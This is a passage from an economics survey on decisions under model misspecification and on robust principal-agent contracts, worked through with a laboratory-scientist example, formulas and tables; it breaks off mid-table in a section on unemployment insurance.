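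Uniform misspecification concern requires λ to be the same for every model. Suppose the scientist learns that the optimistic model fits best and considers a bet on success, or learns that the pessimistic model fits best and considers a bet on failure. Each bet has a 0.8 probability of winning under the model that fits best, so the condition requires him to value both bets at the same sure amount, which is 0.588 when λ = 2. The condition would be too strict for a laboratory that has studied easy projects closely but has barely studied hard ones, because its scientists would have reason to use a larger λ for the pessimistic model.

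Uncertainty neutrality over models is the condition that makes the criterion a plain average of the multiplier values. Suppose a change in the contract gives the scientist 0.1 utils more when the project is hard. The condition requires that the gain he would accept instead when the project is easy does not depend on how well off he was to begin with. Without this condition, Lanzani obtains a more general criterion that applies a curved function to the multiplier values before averaging them.

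The theorem requires at least three models, each with at least three possible outcomes that are equally likely under that model. Under these conditions, a person's choices satisfy the axioms if and only if they follow ARC, and the choices reveal the weights uniquely.

Suppose a bet pays 1 util if the project is hard, whether or not it succeeds. The payoff is constant within each model, so the adversary gains nothing by distorting the outcome probabilities, and the bet is worth 0.5 under ARC. Someone who also lets the adversary change the weights, with λ = 2, values it at 0.283. An employer could therefore check whether the scientist really accepts her weights by asking what he would pay for the bet, as long as both can eventually find out whether the project was hard.

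### Is ARC neutral towards ambiguity?

Lanzani describes ARC as ambiguity neutral because it averages the multiplier values without a further penalty for their variation. In *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics*, Van Oosten and Wang (2026) instead call a closely related criterion ambiguity-seeking. That criterion, which Shapiro, Zhou and Lin proposed in 2023, sets a hard limit on the relative entropy from each model. Van Oosten and Wang chose the label because greater dispersion of the models around an unchanged mean never makes an option worse, which is also true of ARC.

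The disagreement is about the benchmark. Lanzani looks at how the person combines the values she has already adjusted for misspecification, and she combines them linearly. Van Oosten and Wang compare the combined value with the value the same cautious person would give the mean model. For the bet, the combined value is 0.342 and the mean model's value is 0.283, so by their standard she likes the ambiguity.

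Ellsberg's urn with three colours shows that the difference affects behaviour. Lanzani mentions Ellsberg's paradox as an example of the violations of the sure-thing principle that the axioms permit. Suppose that the 60 balls that are not red are all black or all yellow, with even weights, and that a person applies ARC to these two compositions with λ = 2. For a prize of 1 util she values the bets as follows:

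| Bet | ARC value | What most people prefer |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.170 | preferred to black |
| Black | 0.215 | |
| Black or yellow | 0.430 | preferred to red or yellow |
| Red or yellow | 0.585 | |

She violates the sure-thing principle in the opposite direction to most people, because she distrusts the one-third chance of red as much as any other probability, even though the experimenter has told her that 30 of the 90 balls are red. If she trusted the colour probabilities for each composition, as she should, ARC would reduce to expected utility and she would be indifferent within each pair of bets. Ellsberg's choices reflect doubt about the weights on the compositions, a kind of doubt that ARC leaves out, so they are not evidence for ARC. Modelling a person with both kinds of doubt requires a positive λ_µ as well.

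### Preferring simple worst cases

ARC measures the plausibility of a distorted model only by its distance from a structured one. Fudenberg and Mudekereza (2026), in *Complexity and Misspecification*, suggest that people also find simple stories about failure more compelling than complicated ones. They add a term to the adversary's penalty. For each model q he now minimises

E_p[x] + (1/λ) KL(p‖q) + s H(p)

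where H(p) = −Σ_y p(y) log p(y) is the Shannon entropy of p, which is high when the probability is spread over many outcomes and zero when one outcome is certain. A positive s makes diffuse distributions expensive for the adversary and so pushes him towards concentrated ones. As in ARC, the person averages the results with the weights.

When s is below 1/λ, collecting the logarithms turns the problem back into a multiplier problem, apart from a constant. The reference model becomes proportional to q(y) raised to the power 1/(1 − λs), and the degree of distrust becomes λ/(1 − λs). With λ = 2 and s = 0.25, the power is 2 and the distrust is 4. The optimistic forecast rises from 0.8 to 0.94, but the greater distrust more than offsets this, and the worst-case chance of success falls from 0.35 to 0.23. Fudenberg and Mudekereza conclude that preferences with a moderate taste for simplicity stay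 within the ARC family, but with transformed models. An observer who assumes ordinary ARC could therefore overestimate how much a person distrusts her models.

Once s reaches 1/λ, the criterion no longer belongs to the family. The adversary puts all the probability on one outcome in each model, and increasing s further does not change choices.

The added term can raise the value of a safe action for reasons unrelated to its payoff. In the running example of *Complexity and Misspecification*, the safe action pays a fixed amount whether the outcome is good or bad, and the two outcomes are equally likely. The entropy of the outcome still enters the formula and, with λ = 2 and s = 0.25, adds 0.173 utils to the action's value. It would add nothing if the outcome were certain. Part of the tilt towards safety that the paper reports may therefore come from how the modeller describes outcomes that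 do not affect the payoff.

### What is the weight of a false model?

All these criteria use weights that add up to one, and ARC assumes that the decision maker trusts them. There is a simple argument that this trust makes no sense. A probability must be the probability of some event, and the natural event for µ(q) is that q is the correct model. But a person who thinks that every model is wrong gives each of these events a probability of zero. The weights then cannot add up to one, so they are not probabilities and he cannot trust them as such.

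One could deny that a weight has to be a probability. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* at one point describes the weights as an averaging device. This reading keeps the formula but removes the reason to believe in it. The scientist accepts the weights because the laboratory's records support them, and records can support a claim about projects but not a choice of averaging device.

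Another response is that the scientist fears only that all the models are wrong. If he thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that one of the two forecasts is correct, he could read the weights as conditional on that case, giving each forecast an even chance. But the weights would then not apply to the 30 per cent chance that both are wrong, which is the case ARC is meant to handle.

The most promising proposal, from *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, is to interpret µ(q) as the probability that q is the best approximation to the truth, as measured by the decision maker's own penalty, rather than the probability that q is true. Barring ties, exactly one model is the best approximation even if all of them are false, so the weights can again add up to one. In the example, relative entropy makes the pessimistic model the better fit whenever the true success rate is below 0.5, so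 its weight is the probability that the rate is below 0.5.

The event depends on how one measures fit, but the choice of measure need not matter much. For forecasts of 0.2 and 0.5, relative entropy puts the dividing line at a true rate of 0.339, and the penalty behind the mean-variance rule puts it at 0.333. Two people using these penalties would disagree about the weights only if they thought the true rate might well lie between the two figures.

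More importantly, on this reading, trusting the weights does not commit the scientist to the mean model. Suppose he thinks the true rate is either 0.1 or 0.6, with equal probability. The pessimistic forecast fits better in the first case and the optimistic one in the second, so he agrees with weights of one half each. But his own probability of success is 0.35, while the mean model's is 0.5. This suits ARC, which separates trust in the weights from commitment to the mean model, but it also means that he would have no reason to use the mean model even if λ were zero.

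The weights can instead be probabilities of different kinds of project. Andrews and colleagues show that a quantity meant to keep its meaning when the model is wrong can be difficult to define. If patients in a trial affect one another, the average outcome without treatment could mean the average when nobody is treated or when half of the other patients are, and the researcher has to choose. The laboratory likewise needs a definition of "hard" that does not refer to its forecast. If a hard project is defined as one that succeeds 20 per cent of the time, a project with a success rate of 19 per cent is neither hard nor easy.

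This reading suits the laboratory better than the best-fit reading because the head can base the weights on a count of how many past projects were hard. Under the best-fit reading, she would need to know the true success rate of every past project to learn how often each forecast was the best approximation. One success or failure per project does not reveal that rate.

Neither reading fully justifies trusting the weights after new evidence arrives. Lanzani's decision maker updates them by Bayes' rule, using the structured models' probabilities for the evidence, which she distrusts. Suppose that the true success rate is 0.4 for hard projects and 0.6 for easy ones, and that the two kinds are equally likely. After one success, the probability that the project is easy is 0.6, but updating with the laboratory's forecasts of 0.2 and 0.8 gives a weight of 0.8. The same figures apply if the weights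 are probabilities of best fit, since the optimistic forecast is closer to 0.6 and the pessimistic one to 0.4.

Van Oosten and Wang's discussion of misspecification uses a theorem that Robert Berk proved in 1966. Under suitable conditions, Bayes' rule concentrates the weights on the model with the lowest relative entropy from the truth as evidence accumulates. The weights therefore tend to settle on the closest model, but they can do so too quickly. If the true rate is 0.6, each trial in the example adds an average of 0.277 to the log odds in favour of the optimistic forecast, when the correct figure is 0.081. A scientist who accepts the laboratory's initial weights but doubts its forecasts should therefore also doubt the weights it reports after the first few experiments.

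## Contracts when the principal doubts the model

So far the scientist has doubted the model, but most research on contracts under misspecification assumes that the principal does, on the grounds that the agent runs the technology and so knows it better. In *Robust Contracts in Continuous Time*, Miao and Rivera (2016) assume that the agent knows the output distribution his effort produces, while the principal lacks the information to trust it. Ling, Miao and Wang (2021), in *Robust Financial Contracting and Investment*, have start-ups in mind. A young firm has very little data, and its investors rarely agree with the entrepreneur about future cash flows.

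### Fear of unknown actions

Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, set out to explain why many real contracts pay the agent a fixed share of output, although textbook models predict more complicated contracts. The principal in his model trusts the costs and output distributions of the actions she knows about, but fears that the agent may have others. She has no prior over these other actions, and judges each contract by its lowest expected profit across all sets of actions that include the known ones.

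Suppose the laboratory head knows of two things the scientist can do. Serious work costs him 0.25 and produces a result worth 0, 4 or 8, with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Coasting costs him nothing and produces 0 or 4 with even odds. Expected output is 4 with serious work and 2 with coasting. Both care only about expected money, and she can never pay him less than zero, a restriction economists call limited liability.

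If these are his only actions, her best contract pays a bonus of 1 for a result worth 8 and nothing otherwise. On average, the bonus just compensates him for his effort, and she keeps 3.75. But if he also knows a trick that takes no effort and yields 8 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise, he prefers it, because serious work gives him no net gain. Her expected profit then falls to 0.07.

If she now offers him a quarter of output, serious work gives him ¼ × 4 − 0.25 = 0.75, so whatever else he can do, he will choose something that pays him at least 0.75 on average. She keeps three times what she pays him, so her expected profit is at least 2.25. Her worst case is that he takes a costless action with an expected output of 3.

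In general, a share α and a known action with expected output E and cost c guarantee her

((1 − α)/α)(αE − c) = E + c − αE − c/α

The guarantee is largest at α = √(c/E), where it equals (√E − √c)². This gives a share of a quarter and a guarantee of 2.25 for serious work, compared with a share of zero and a guarantee of 2 for coasting, so the principal offers a quarter share.

### Why a share beats a bonus

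A bonus of 4 for a top result also gives the scientist 0.75 from serious work. But he could earn just as much from a costless action that yields 8 with probability 0.1875 and 0 otherwise, which would leave the principal with only 0.75. Carroll's proof shows how to improve any such contract.

On a graph of pay against output, the bonus contract consists of the points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (8, 4). The expected output and expected pay of any action give a point in the triangle with these corners. The scientist will only choose actions with an expected pay of 0.75 or more. The worst of these for the head is at (1.5, 0.75), on the edge from (0, 0) to (8, 4).

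That edge is a contract that pays the agent half of output. It never pays less than the bonus did, and it raises his payoff from serious work to 1.75. Since the principal now keeps as much as she pays him, her guarantee rises from 0.75 to 1.75. For any contract, Carroll uses the line that touches the set of possible points at the worst point. If this line pays the agent something for zero output, the principal can drop that fixed payment without changing his choice.

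The argument depends on limited liability. Without it, the head could sell the project to the scientist for 3.75 and would not care what else the scientist could do. The argument also requires a wide range of possible unknown actions. One such action is enough to hurt the head, but Carroll notes that the result need not hold if every unknown action must be close to a known one.

A principal with a different doubt may also offer a share of output. In *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (2018), the principal knows each action's cost and expected output but not the distribution around that expectation. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026) presents this result alongside Carroll's. An eighth of output makes the scientist just willing to work, because working raises his expected pay by an eighth of 2, which equals the cost of his effort. The head keeps 3.5 in expectation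 whatever the distributions are. A bonus for top results has no such guarantee, since serious work might always produce exactly 4 and never earn the bonus. Guarding against unknown actions instead doubles the share from an eighth to a quarter and lowers the guarantee from 3.5 to 2.25.

### Drawing the share by lot

Carroll suspected that a principal could do better by choosing her contract at random, and left the question open. Kambhampati (2022), in *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem*, proved that she can whenever the best fixed share is above zero. Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts*, then found the best lottery. Every contract in it is still a share of output. Write U(α) for the agent's payoff from his best known action when his share is α. The principal's guarantee is the largest value of

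U(α) / (−log(1 − α))

and if α* is the share that attains it, she draws a share between 0 and α* from the cumulative distribution log(1 − α)/log(1 − α*). In the laboratory, α* is about 0.33 and the guarantee rises from 2.25 to 2.67.

The scientist sees the share before he acts, so the lottery does not make his decision riskier. It hedges against the adversary, who must fix the set of actions before the draw. With the share fixed at a quarter, the worst action the adversary could add was a costless one with an expected output of 3. Under the lottery, the same action leaves the head with at least 2.25 after every draw, and nearly always with more.

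If the adversary could act after seeing the draw, the lottery would not help and Carroll's fixed share would again be best. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that a lottery held just before the offer should not affect what the agent is able to do. This argument is convincing for the scientist, whose tricks do not depend on the lottery's result, but it weakens the theory's explanation of real contracts. The gain from randomising grows without limit as the cost of the only known action approaches its expected output, yet employers rarely draw commission rates by lot. The worst-case theory still explains why contracts are linear, but a fixed share requires some further explanation.

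### When both sides are pessimistic

In Dumav and Khan (2019), *Moral Hazard, Uncertain Technologies, and Linear Contracts*, the principal knows every action and its cost, but not which output distribution it produces. Each party considers a set of possible distributions for each action. The agent is at least as well informed as the principal, so his set lies inside the principal's. Both judge a contract by its worst case.

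The head and the scientist need not fear the same case. Suppose serious work fails a quarter of the time, but the chance of a top result could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.35. If the head pays a bonus of 5 for a top result, she keeps 3 from it and 4 from a middling one, so she fears that top results are common, while the scientist fears that they are rare. If the scientist gets a share of output instead, both fear that the chance is only 0.15, because both gain from higher output. Dumav and Khan attribute the advantage of linear contracts to this alignment. Their formula for the share has the same form as Carroll's, with the lowest expected output in place of E, so more ambiguity raises the agent's share. In this example it rises from 0.25 to about 0.26.

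The mechanism is sound, but the theorem is too strong because it covers any sets with more than one member. If each set contains the known distribution from before, mixed with up to 1 per cent of anything else, a bonus of 1.01 for a top result keeps the scientist at work and guarantees the head 3.71. The best linear contract has to give him 0.126 of output and guarantees the head only 3.46. The proof replaces the bonus with a flatter payment that seems to protect both parties, but it does not account for the fact that the scientist could then save effort by coasting. A linear contract is best only if the sets are broad enough for the mismatch between the parties' fears to matter more than the cost of incentives.

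### A penalty on the expected cash flow

Miao and Rivera replace the set of possible models with the entropy penalty of the multiplier criterion. Miao and Rivera (2013), in an earlier draft with the same title, give a one-period version. With a risk-neutral principal, she chooses the wage w to maximise

min_p { Σ_y p(y)[y − w(y)] + (1/λ) KL(p‖q) }

where q is the output distribution under the intended action. The agent trusts q, so his participation and incentive constraints are the standard ones.

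Take the scientist's original project, where success has probability 0.5 if he works and he needs at least 1 more after success than after failure. Success is worth 4 to the head, and the payments are now in money rather than utils. Suppose that she has promised him expected pay of 1, and that her λ is 0.5. Compare two ways of keeping the promise:

| Pay after success, failure | Her profit after success, failure | Her worst-case chance of success | Value to her |
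|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5, 0.5 | 2.5, −0.5 | 0.18 | 0.48 |
| 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 0.27 | 0.76 |

Her expected profit under q is 1 with either contract, so she would be indifferent if she trusted the forecast. Because she doubts it, she prefers the second contract, whose gap of 2 is twice what incentives require. She does better by having the scientist bear the uncertainty, because he does not doubt the forecast. He thinks success has probability 0.5, while under the second contract she acts as if it were 0.27. The difference depends on the contract as well as on her doubt, since under the first contract she would act as if the probability were 0.18.

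If she had promised only 0.5, just one contract would satisfy limited liability and induce work. It would pay 1 after success and 0 after failure, and the incentive constraint would bind.

The continuous-time model has the same pattern. A project produces cash at an average rate µ, with random shocks of size σ. The agent can divert cash, but enjoys only a fraction k of what he takes. The contract tracks his continuation value W, which is the expected value of what he has yet to receive. A shock of size σ to cash flow changes W by an amount φ, and he stays honest only if φ is at least kσ. If W falls to zero, the investors liquidate the project at a loss. If the investors do not doubt the model, they keep φ at its minimum, because a higher φ makes liquidation more likely.

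Now let an adversary lower the average shock by h, at a penalty of h²/(2λ) per unit of time. If F(W) is the principal's value, a unit shock changes her position by

s = σ + φF′(W)

The first term is the cash, and the second is the effect of changing what the principal owes the agent. The adversary's best choice is h = λs, which lowers the principal's objective by λs²/2, so she wants s to be small.

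When W is high, each extra unit the principal owes the agent costs her money, so F′ is negative and a higher φ lowers s. She therefore passes uncertainty to the agent, and the incentive constraint is slack. When W is low, a bad shock also brings liquidation closer, so a higher φ would make her position worse, and she keeps φ at its minimum. In Miao and Rivera's numerical example, k = 0.2 and σ = 5, so φ is 1 when W is low and reaches 5 at the level of W where the agent starts to receive payments. At that level he bears the whole shock, s is zero, and the two parties' beliefs coincide again.

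The optimal contract depends on what the principal doubts. The 2013 draft also considers a principal who trusts the cash-flow model but is unsure what the agent believes. She exposes him to as little uncertainty as incentives allow, so the incentive constraint always binds.

Ling and colleagues add investment to the model and find the same two regions. They also find that investors with enough distrust may end the contract early, even though they must then pay the entrepreneur more than his outside option. In their calibration, the entrepreneur expects an annual return 3.5 percentage points higher than the return the investors use to value the same project.

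### Trusting the mean but not the volatility

Peter Hansen (2021), in *New Formulations of Ambiguous Volatility with an Application to Optimal Dynamic Contracting*, keeps the same project but changes what the principal doubts. She trusts the average cash flow and fears that the shocks are larger than the model implies. Multiplying their variance by ν² carries a penalty of

(1/(2λ))(ν² − 1 − log ν²)

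per unit of time. The adversary always raises the variance, and raises it most where F is most sharply curved.

This small change reverses Miao and Rivera's result, and the incentive constraint now always binds. The principal is risk-neutral and trusts the mean, so volatile cash flow hurts her only by making liquidation more likely. A higher φ would add to that danger, so she has no reason to pass uncertainty to the agent. She gives the firm a larger credit line and relies less on long-term debt, so the firm has more room to survive bad shocks.

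Peter Hansen treats the continuous-time model as an approximation, because investors see many cash flows only in periodic accounts. This is his reply to the objection that a continuous record of cash flow reveals volatility, so nobody should have lasting doubts about it. He also has to rule out contracts that depend on realised volatility. If the parties could write them, the agent could insure the principal fully at no cost to himself, and her doubt would no longer affect the result.

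### A buyer who partly trusts her prior

*Robust contracting under common value uncertainty* (Auster, 2018) studies hidden information rather than hidden action. A buyer makes an offer to a seller who knows the quality of his good. The buyer knows what each quality is worth to both of them but is unsure how likely each quality is. In the terms used for the laboratory, she trusts the models but doubts the weights.

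Suppose that a low-quality good is worth 1 to the seller and 2 to the buyer, and a high-quality good is worth 3 to the seller and 5 to the buyer. A buyer who trusts a single prior names a price. If the probability of high quality is at least one half, she offers 3, which both kinds of seller accept. Otherwise she offers 1, which only the low-quality seller accepts. Her payoff is uncertain at either price. At 3, for example, she gains 2 if the quality is high but loses 1 if it is low.

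If the buyer knows nothing about the probabilities, she does better with a menu. The seller can either sell for certain at 1.5 or take a one-in-four chance of selling at 3. A low-quality seller expects to gain 0.5 either way, so he is willing to take the first option, while a high-quality seller takes the second. The buyer expects to gain 0.5 from each type of seller, so which type is more common no longer matters to her.

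Auster covers the cases in between with ε-contamination, in which the buyer gives weight 1 − ε to her reference distribution and ε to the worst case. If the probability of high quality is 0.7 under the reference distribution, she offers the common price of 3 until ε reaches about 0.29 and then switches to the menu.

With a continuous range of qualities, the change is gradual. If the seller's own value is uniform between 0 and 1 and the good is always worth 0.5 more to the buyer, the buyer posts a price of 0.5 for ε up to 0.26. At ε = 0.5, sellers who value the good below 0.31 all sell at about 0.45, while the others sell with a probability that falls from 0.39 to 0.10 as their value rises. Above ε = 0.73, the menu gives different terms to sellers with different values. As the buyer's trust in the reference falls, she therefore moves from offering a common price to screening the sellers.

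Risk aversion would not have the same effect. The menu protects the buyer against a mistake about the probabilities, but she may still not get the good. Auster shows that a sufficiently risk-averse buyer may therefore prefer the common price.

### Does broad doubt make contracts simple?

| Work | What the principal trusts | What she distrusts | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carroll | the known actions | whether there are others | a share of output |
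| *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* | costs and expected outputs | output distributions | a share of output |
| Dumav and Khan | actions and costs | output distributions, within sets | a share, if the sets are broad |
| Miao and Rivera | volatility | average cash flow, at a penalty | exposure that rises after good results |
| Peter Hansen | average cash flow | volatility, at a penalty | the least exposure that gives incentives |
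| Auster | what each quality is worth | how likely each quality is | a price or a menu, depending on ε |

The first three rows suggest that a broad worst case leads to simple contracts, while a penalty around a reference model preserves more of that model's detail. The one-period problem with a penalty supports the second half of this claim. Write q_c for the output distribution under coasting. Wherever limited liability does not bind, the best wage is

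w(y) = y + (1/λ) log[A + B(1 − q_c(y)/q(y))]

for two constants A and B. To write this contract, the head needs to know how likely every outcome is under both actions. Carroll's formula requires only the cost and expected output of one action.

But a contract can keep its detail without a penalty. The example with 1 per cent contamination has a hard set and no penalty, and the bonus contract survives because the set is narrow. Miao and Rivera also solve their model with a fixed set of average cash flows. The worst case is then the same at every level of W, but the incentive constraint still binds when W is low. Peter Hansen similarly finds that a fixed interval for volatility and a penalty affect the contract in much the same way, and differ mainly in the beliefs they imply.

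A broad worst case does not always produce a simple contract, either. In Auster's model, a buyer who trusts her prior offers a single price, but a buyer who knows nothing needs a different offer for every quality. Kambhampati and colleagues list several other worst-case models of hidden action in which the best fixed contract is not linear.

A good contract ties the principal's profit to what she still trusts. Carroll's principal can be sure only of what the agent would earn from a known action, and paying him a share of output makes her profit a fixed multiple of his pay. Carroll shows that if she also knows how the least possible cost of an action depends on the expected value of another observable quantity, the best contract may gain a term proportional to that quantity. Auster's buyer can be sure of what each quality is worth, which is what she needs to know to make her profit the same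 for all of them. If her own valuation did not depend on quality, a single price that every seller accepted would equalize her profit, and she would offer that price even if she knew nothing about the probabilities.

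## Contracts when the agent doubts the model

In the laboratory, the head owns the technology and keeps the records, while the scientist is new to both. *Imprecise Beliefs in a Principal Agent Model* (Rigotti, 2001) describes a similar pair, an entrepreneur and a worker with no experience of her company. She cannot see how hard he works, but she can judge better than he can what the work will produce. Her probabilities are among those he considers possible, but he is less sure of them than she is.

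How much the agent doubts the model depends on the job. *The principal-agent problem with smooth ambiguity* (Kellner, 2017) contrasts sales agents, who repeat much the same task, with a scientist hired to develop a new production technique. In a routine job, everyone knows what the usual effort produces but may have little idea what would happen without it, a point Kellner credits to Paolo Ghirardato. In research, adapting an existing technique is fairly predictable, but the outcome of a new approach is uncertain.

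### Every probability must agree

Suppose first that the scientist has Bewley preferences, so that he prefers one option to another only if it is better under every probability he considers. Let P_a be his set of distributions for action a. If he cares only about expected money, the wage w induces a* when

E_p[w] − c(a*) ≥ E_r[w] − c(a) for every p in P_a* and every r in P_a

The lowest expected pay from working, less its cost, must therefore be at least the highest expected pay from coasting, less its cost.

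Suppose he thinks serious work succeeds with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, and coasting with one between 0.2 and 0.3. The head is sure the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.25. As before, work costs him 0.25 and his outside option is worth 0.25. If he trusted her figures, success would have to pay 1 more than failure, and her expected wage bill would be 0.5. Because he doubts them, the gap must satisfy (0.4 − 0.3) × gap ≥ 0.25, so it rises to 2.5. He also values the contract at a success rate of 0.4, and her expected wage bill rises to 0.75.

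If the two sets overlap, no contract will do. Under any distribution they share, the expected pay is the same on both sides, which leaves only the costs, and work costs more. Rigotti avoids this problem with Bewley's inertia assumption, taking the outside option as the status quo. The scientist then rejects coasting unless it beats the outside option under every probability, so the head needs only

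E_r[w] − c(a) ≤ U₀ for at least one r in P_a

The gap falls to 1.25 and the wage bill to 0.625. The same contract works even if he thinks coasting might succeed 45 per cent of the time.

It is debatable whether the outside option is still the status quo once he has signed the contract. But the result does not depend on inertia, because a maxmin agent needs the same contract. His constraint is

min_{p∈P_a*} E_p[w] − c(a*) ≥ min_{r∈P_a} E_r[w] − c(a)

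and at the cheapest contract the left-hand side equals U₀, which turns this into the condition above.

### Why two wages can be enough

Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon (2011), in *Knightian uncertainty and moral hazard*, give conditions under which the only optimal contract for a Bewley agent is a flat payment plus a bonus. The contract pays one wage for some outcomes and a higher wage for all the others. They prove this for an agent with linear utility and extend the result to one whose utility is slightly curved.

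To see why, divide success into a modest and an excellent result, which the head considers equally likely. In the contract without inertia, both pay 2. If she pays 1.9 for a modest result and 2.1 for an excellent one, her expected wage bill stays the same. But the scientist isn't sure how successes divide between the two. If he thinks that excellent results might account for only 0.15 of the 0.4 probability of success, his worst-case pay from working falls by 0.01. If he also thinks that most successes from coasting might be excellent, his best-case pay from coasting rises. Both changes weaken his incentive to work, so the head does better to pay the same wage for both results.

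The argument requires the agent to doubt the probability of every outcome. Rigotti shows that if the principal and agent agree exactly on how likely one outcome is under each action, and effort changes that probability, the principal can make pay depend only on whether that outcome occurs. A risk-neutral agent will then work for expected pay that does no more than compensate him for his effort and for giving up his outside option.

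Doubt also rules out a standard solution to the hidden-action problem with a risk-neutral agent, which is to sell him the project. If success is worth 4, the scientist would pay at most 0.4 × 4 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 1.1 for the project, less than the 2 − 0.625 = 1.375 the head earns by employing him. Rigotti suggests that this could explain who owns firms, since the people who are most certain about a technology will value it most.

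*Moral Hazard with Non-Additive Uncertainty* (Dumav and Khan, 2018) shows that a flat payment plus a bonus can also induce effort from maxmin agents and from agents who weigh the worst case against the best. The result requires that costlier actions make good results more likely, and it limits how fast that likelihood can rise with cost. Dumav and Khan do not examine whether this contract is the cheapest.

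### Doubt about which model holds

Kellner's agent trusts each model but doubts which one holds, and he has the smooth ambiguity preferences introduced earlier. When his aversion to ambiguity does not change with his level of utility, he values a contract at its expected utility under the mean model minus a premium

F_a(x) = (1/λ) log Σ_q µ_a(q) exp(−λ(E_q[x] − E_q̄_a[x]))

where µ_a gives the weights on the models for action a, and x is the contract in utils. The incentive constraint is

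E_q̄_a*[x] − c(a*) − F_a*(x) ≥ E_q̄_a[x] − c(a) − F_a(x)

Ambiguity about the intended action makes both the participation and incentive constraints harder to satisfy, while ambiguity about the alternative action makes the incentive constraint easier to satisfy and does not affect the participation constraint.

The next table applies this to the laboratory with λ = 1 and the logarithmic utility of the original contract. The mean success rates are 0.5 and 0.25 throughout.

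| Success with work | Success with coasting | Gap in utils | Expected wage bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.86 |
| 0.2 or 0.8 | 0.25 | 1.29 | 2.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 or 0.45 | 0.93 | 1.83 |

In the last row, the scientist's dislike of ambiguity makes coasting less attractive, so the head can offer a smaller bonus. Kellner proves that with two actions, ambiguity aversion never raises profit if the action that takes more effort is the more ambiguous one, but may raise it if that action is the less ambiguous one. A firm could therefore gain from its workers' dislike of ambiguity in a routine job and lose from it in research.

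Adding ambiguity differs from making the agent more averse to it. If the same extra spread in success rates affects both actions, profit can rise only if the costlier action was already more ambiguous. The extra spread then narrows the relative difference in ambiguity between the actions, which can ease the incentive constraint enough to offset the higher premium the agent needs to take part.

Wages may also stop rising with output. In one of Kellner's examples, an agent markets a product to two customers. If the agent exerts effort, the first customer buys with probability 0.5, and the second with probability 0.5 − d, 0.5 or 0.5 + d. The chance of exactly one sale is 0.5 in all three cases, while the chances of no sale and of two sales are uncertain. If the agent minds ambiguity much more than risk, the best contract pays most for one sale, even though two sales are better for the firm and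 stronger evidence of effort. This contract fails if the agent can hide a sale.

With more than one agent, the principal can sometimes remove the ambiguity from pay. *Tournaments as a Response to Ambiguity Aversion in Incentive Contracts* (Kellner) studies two agents who face the same unknown success rates. Suppose two scientists work on similar compounds, which are either both hard or both easy. If only one succeeds, he gets a prize of 1 on top of his normal pay and the other loses 1. When both work, each is as likely to win as to lose whatever the success rate, so his expected pay is not ambiguous. If one coasts, he loses 0.25 on average, which cancels out the effort he saves. The size of that loss is also ambiguous, which deters him further. If the scientists are risk-neutral, the principal pays no more than if she could watch them work. The scheme would not work as well if one compound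 could be hard and the other easy.

### When the principal makes the contract ambiguous

An agent who trusts the models completely may still not know how he will be paid. Dütting, Feldman and colleagues (2024), in *Ambiguous Contracts*, consider a principal who creates this uncertainty on purpose. She announces a set τ of possible pay scales, and the agent, who is a maxmin decision maker, judges each action by the worst of them:

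min_{t∈τ} E_q_a*[t] − c(a*) ≥ min_{t∈τ} E_q_a[t] − c(a)

Here q_a is the one model for action a, which both parties accept. A version of one of their examples shows how she gains. A project can yield a new material, a new process or nothing, and either result is worth 2 to the head. The scientist has four choices:

| What he does | Cost | Material | Process | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
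| chemistry only | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| engineering only | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| both | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The best unambiguous contract pays 1 for either result. If he does both parts, he is left with 0.25 after his costs, the same as if he did only one, and the head keeps 1. Suppose she instead promises 1.5 for one of the two results but leaves it unclear which. If he does both parts, his expected pay is 0.75 whichever result earns the bonus. If he does only the chemistry, the bonus may turn out to be for the process, and he would get nothing. He therefore does both and just covers his costs, while she keeps 1.25.

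The principal's threat is credible because she expects to pay the same under either pay scale. If the agent has only two actions, she cannot gain from ambiguity. With n actions and no outcome that loses her money, an ambiguous contract can earn her up to n − 1 times as much as the best clear one. The ratio cannot be higher because a clear contract that pays the agent a fixed share of output already guarantees her at least 1/(n − 1) of the largest possible surplus. If some outcomes lose her money, the ratio has no limit.

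The gain disappears if the scientist can toss a coin between chemistry and engineering. Each result then has a probability of 0.25, so his expected pay is 0.375 whichever result earns the bonus. After the cost of 0.25 he has 0.125 left, which is better than doing both. To stop him, the head must raise expected pay to 1, as in the clear contract. Dütting and colleagues use the min-max theorem for zero-sum games to prove in general that, if the agent can randomise, for every ambiguous contract there is a clear one that induces the same behaviour and gives both parties the same payoffs.

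But tossing a coin protects him only if it still reassures him after he sees the result. Once he knows he is to do the chemistry, he may again fear that the bonus is for the process. Dütting and colleagues note that economists disagree about whether such randomisation removes ambiguity, and their main results assume that it does not.

The agent could instead insist on a share of output. The smaller of two shares never pays more than the larger, whatever the outcome, so the agent can treat the smaller one as the contract, and the principal gains nothing by being vague. The share here protects the agent from the principal, whereas Carroll's principal offered one because she feared what the agent might do. A contract with many hidden pay scales would be hard to write, and *Succinct Ambiguous Contracts* (2025) works out the best ambiguous contract when the number of pay scales is limited.

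### A multiplier agent looking for work

Van Nieuwerburgh (2001), in *Robustness and Optimal Contracts*, applies multiplier preferences to unemployment insurance. An agency (the principal) pays benefits to an unemployed worker (the agent) but cannot observe his job search. In the standard model, benefits fall the longer the worker is unemployed, since steady benefits would weaken his incentive to search. In Van Nieuwerburgh's calibrated model, both parties fear that the probability they assign to finding a job is wrong. The more the worker doubts this probability, the harder he searches and the less the agency has to cut benefits. With enough doubt, the optimal benefit is constant.

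For a single period, the worker's incentive constraint is

−(1/λ) log E_q_a*[exp(−λx)] − c(a*) ≥ −(1/λ) log E_q_a[exp(−λx)] − c(a)

Suppose a job is worth 1 util more than unemployment, and hard search raises the chance of finding one by 0.3. The table shows what hard search is worth to the worker, before subtracting the effort it takes, from two starting points.

| Chance with little search | Chance with hard search | Value of hard search if he trusts the model | Value with λ = 2 |
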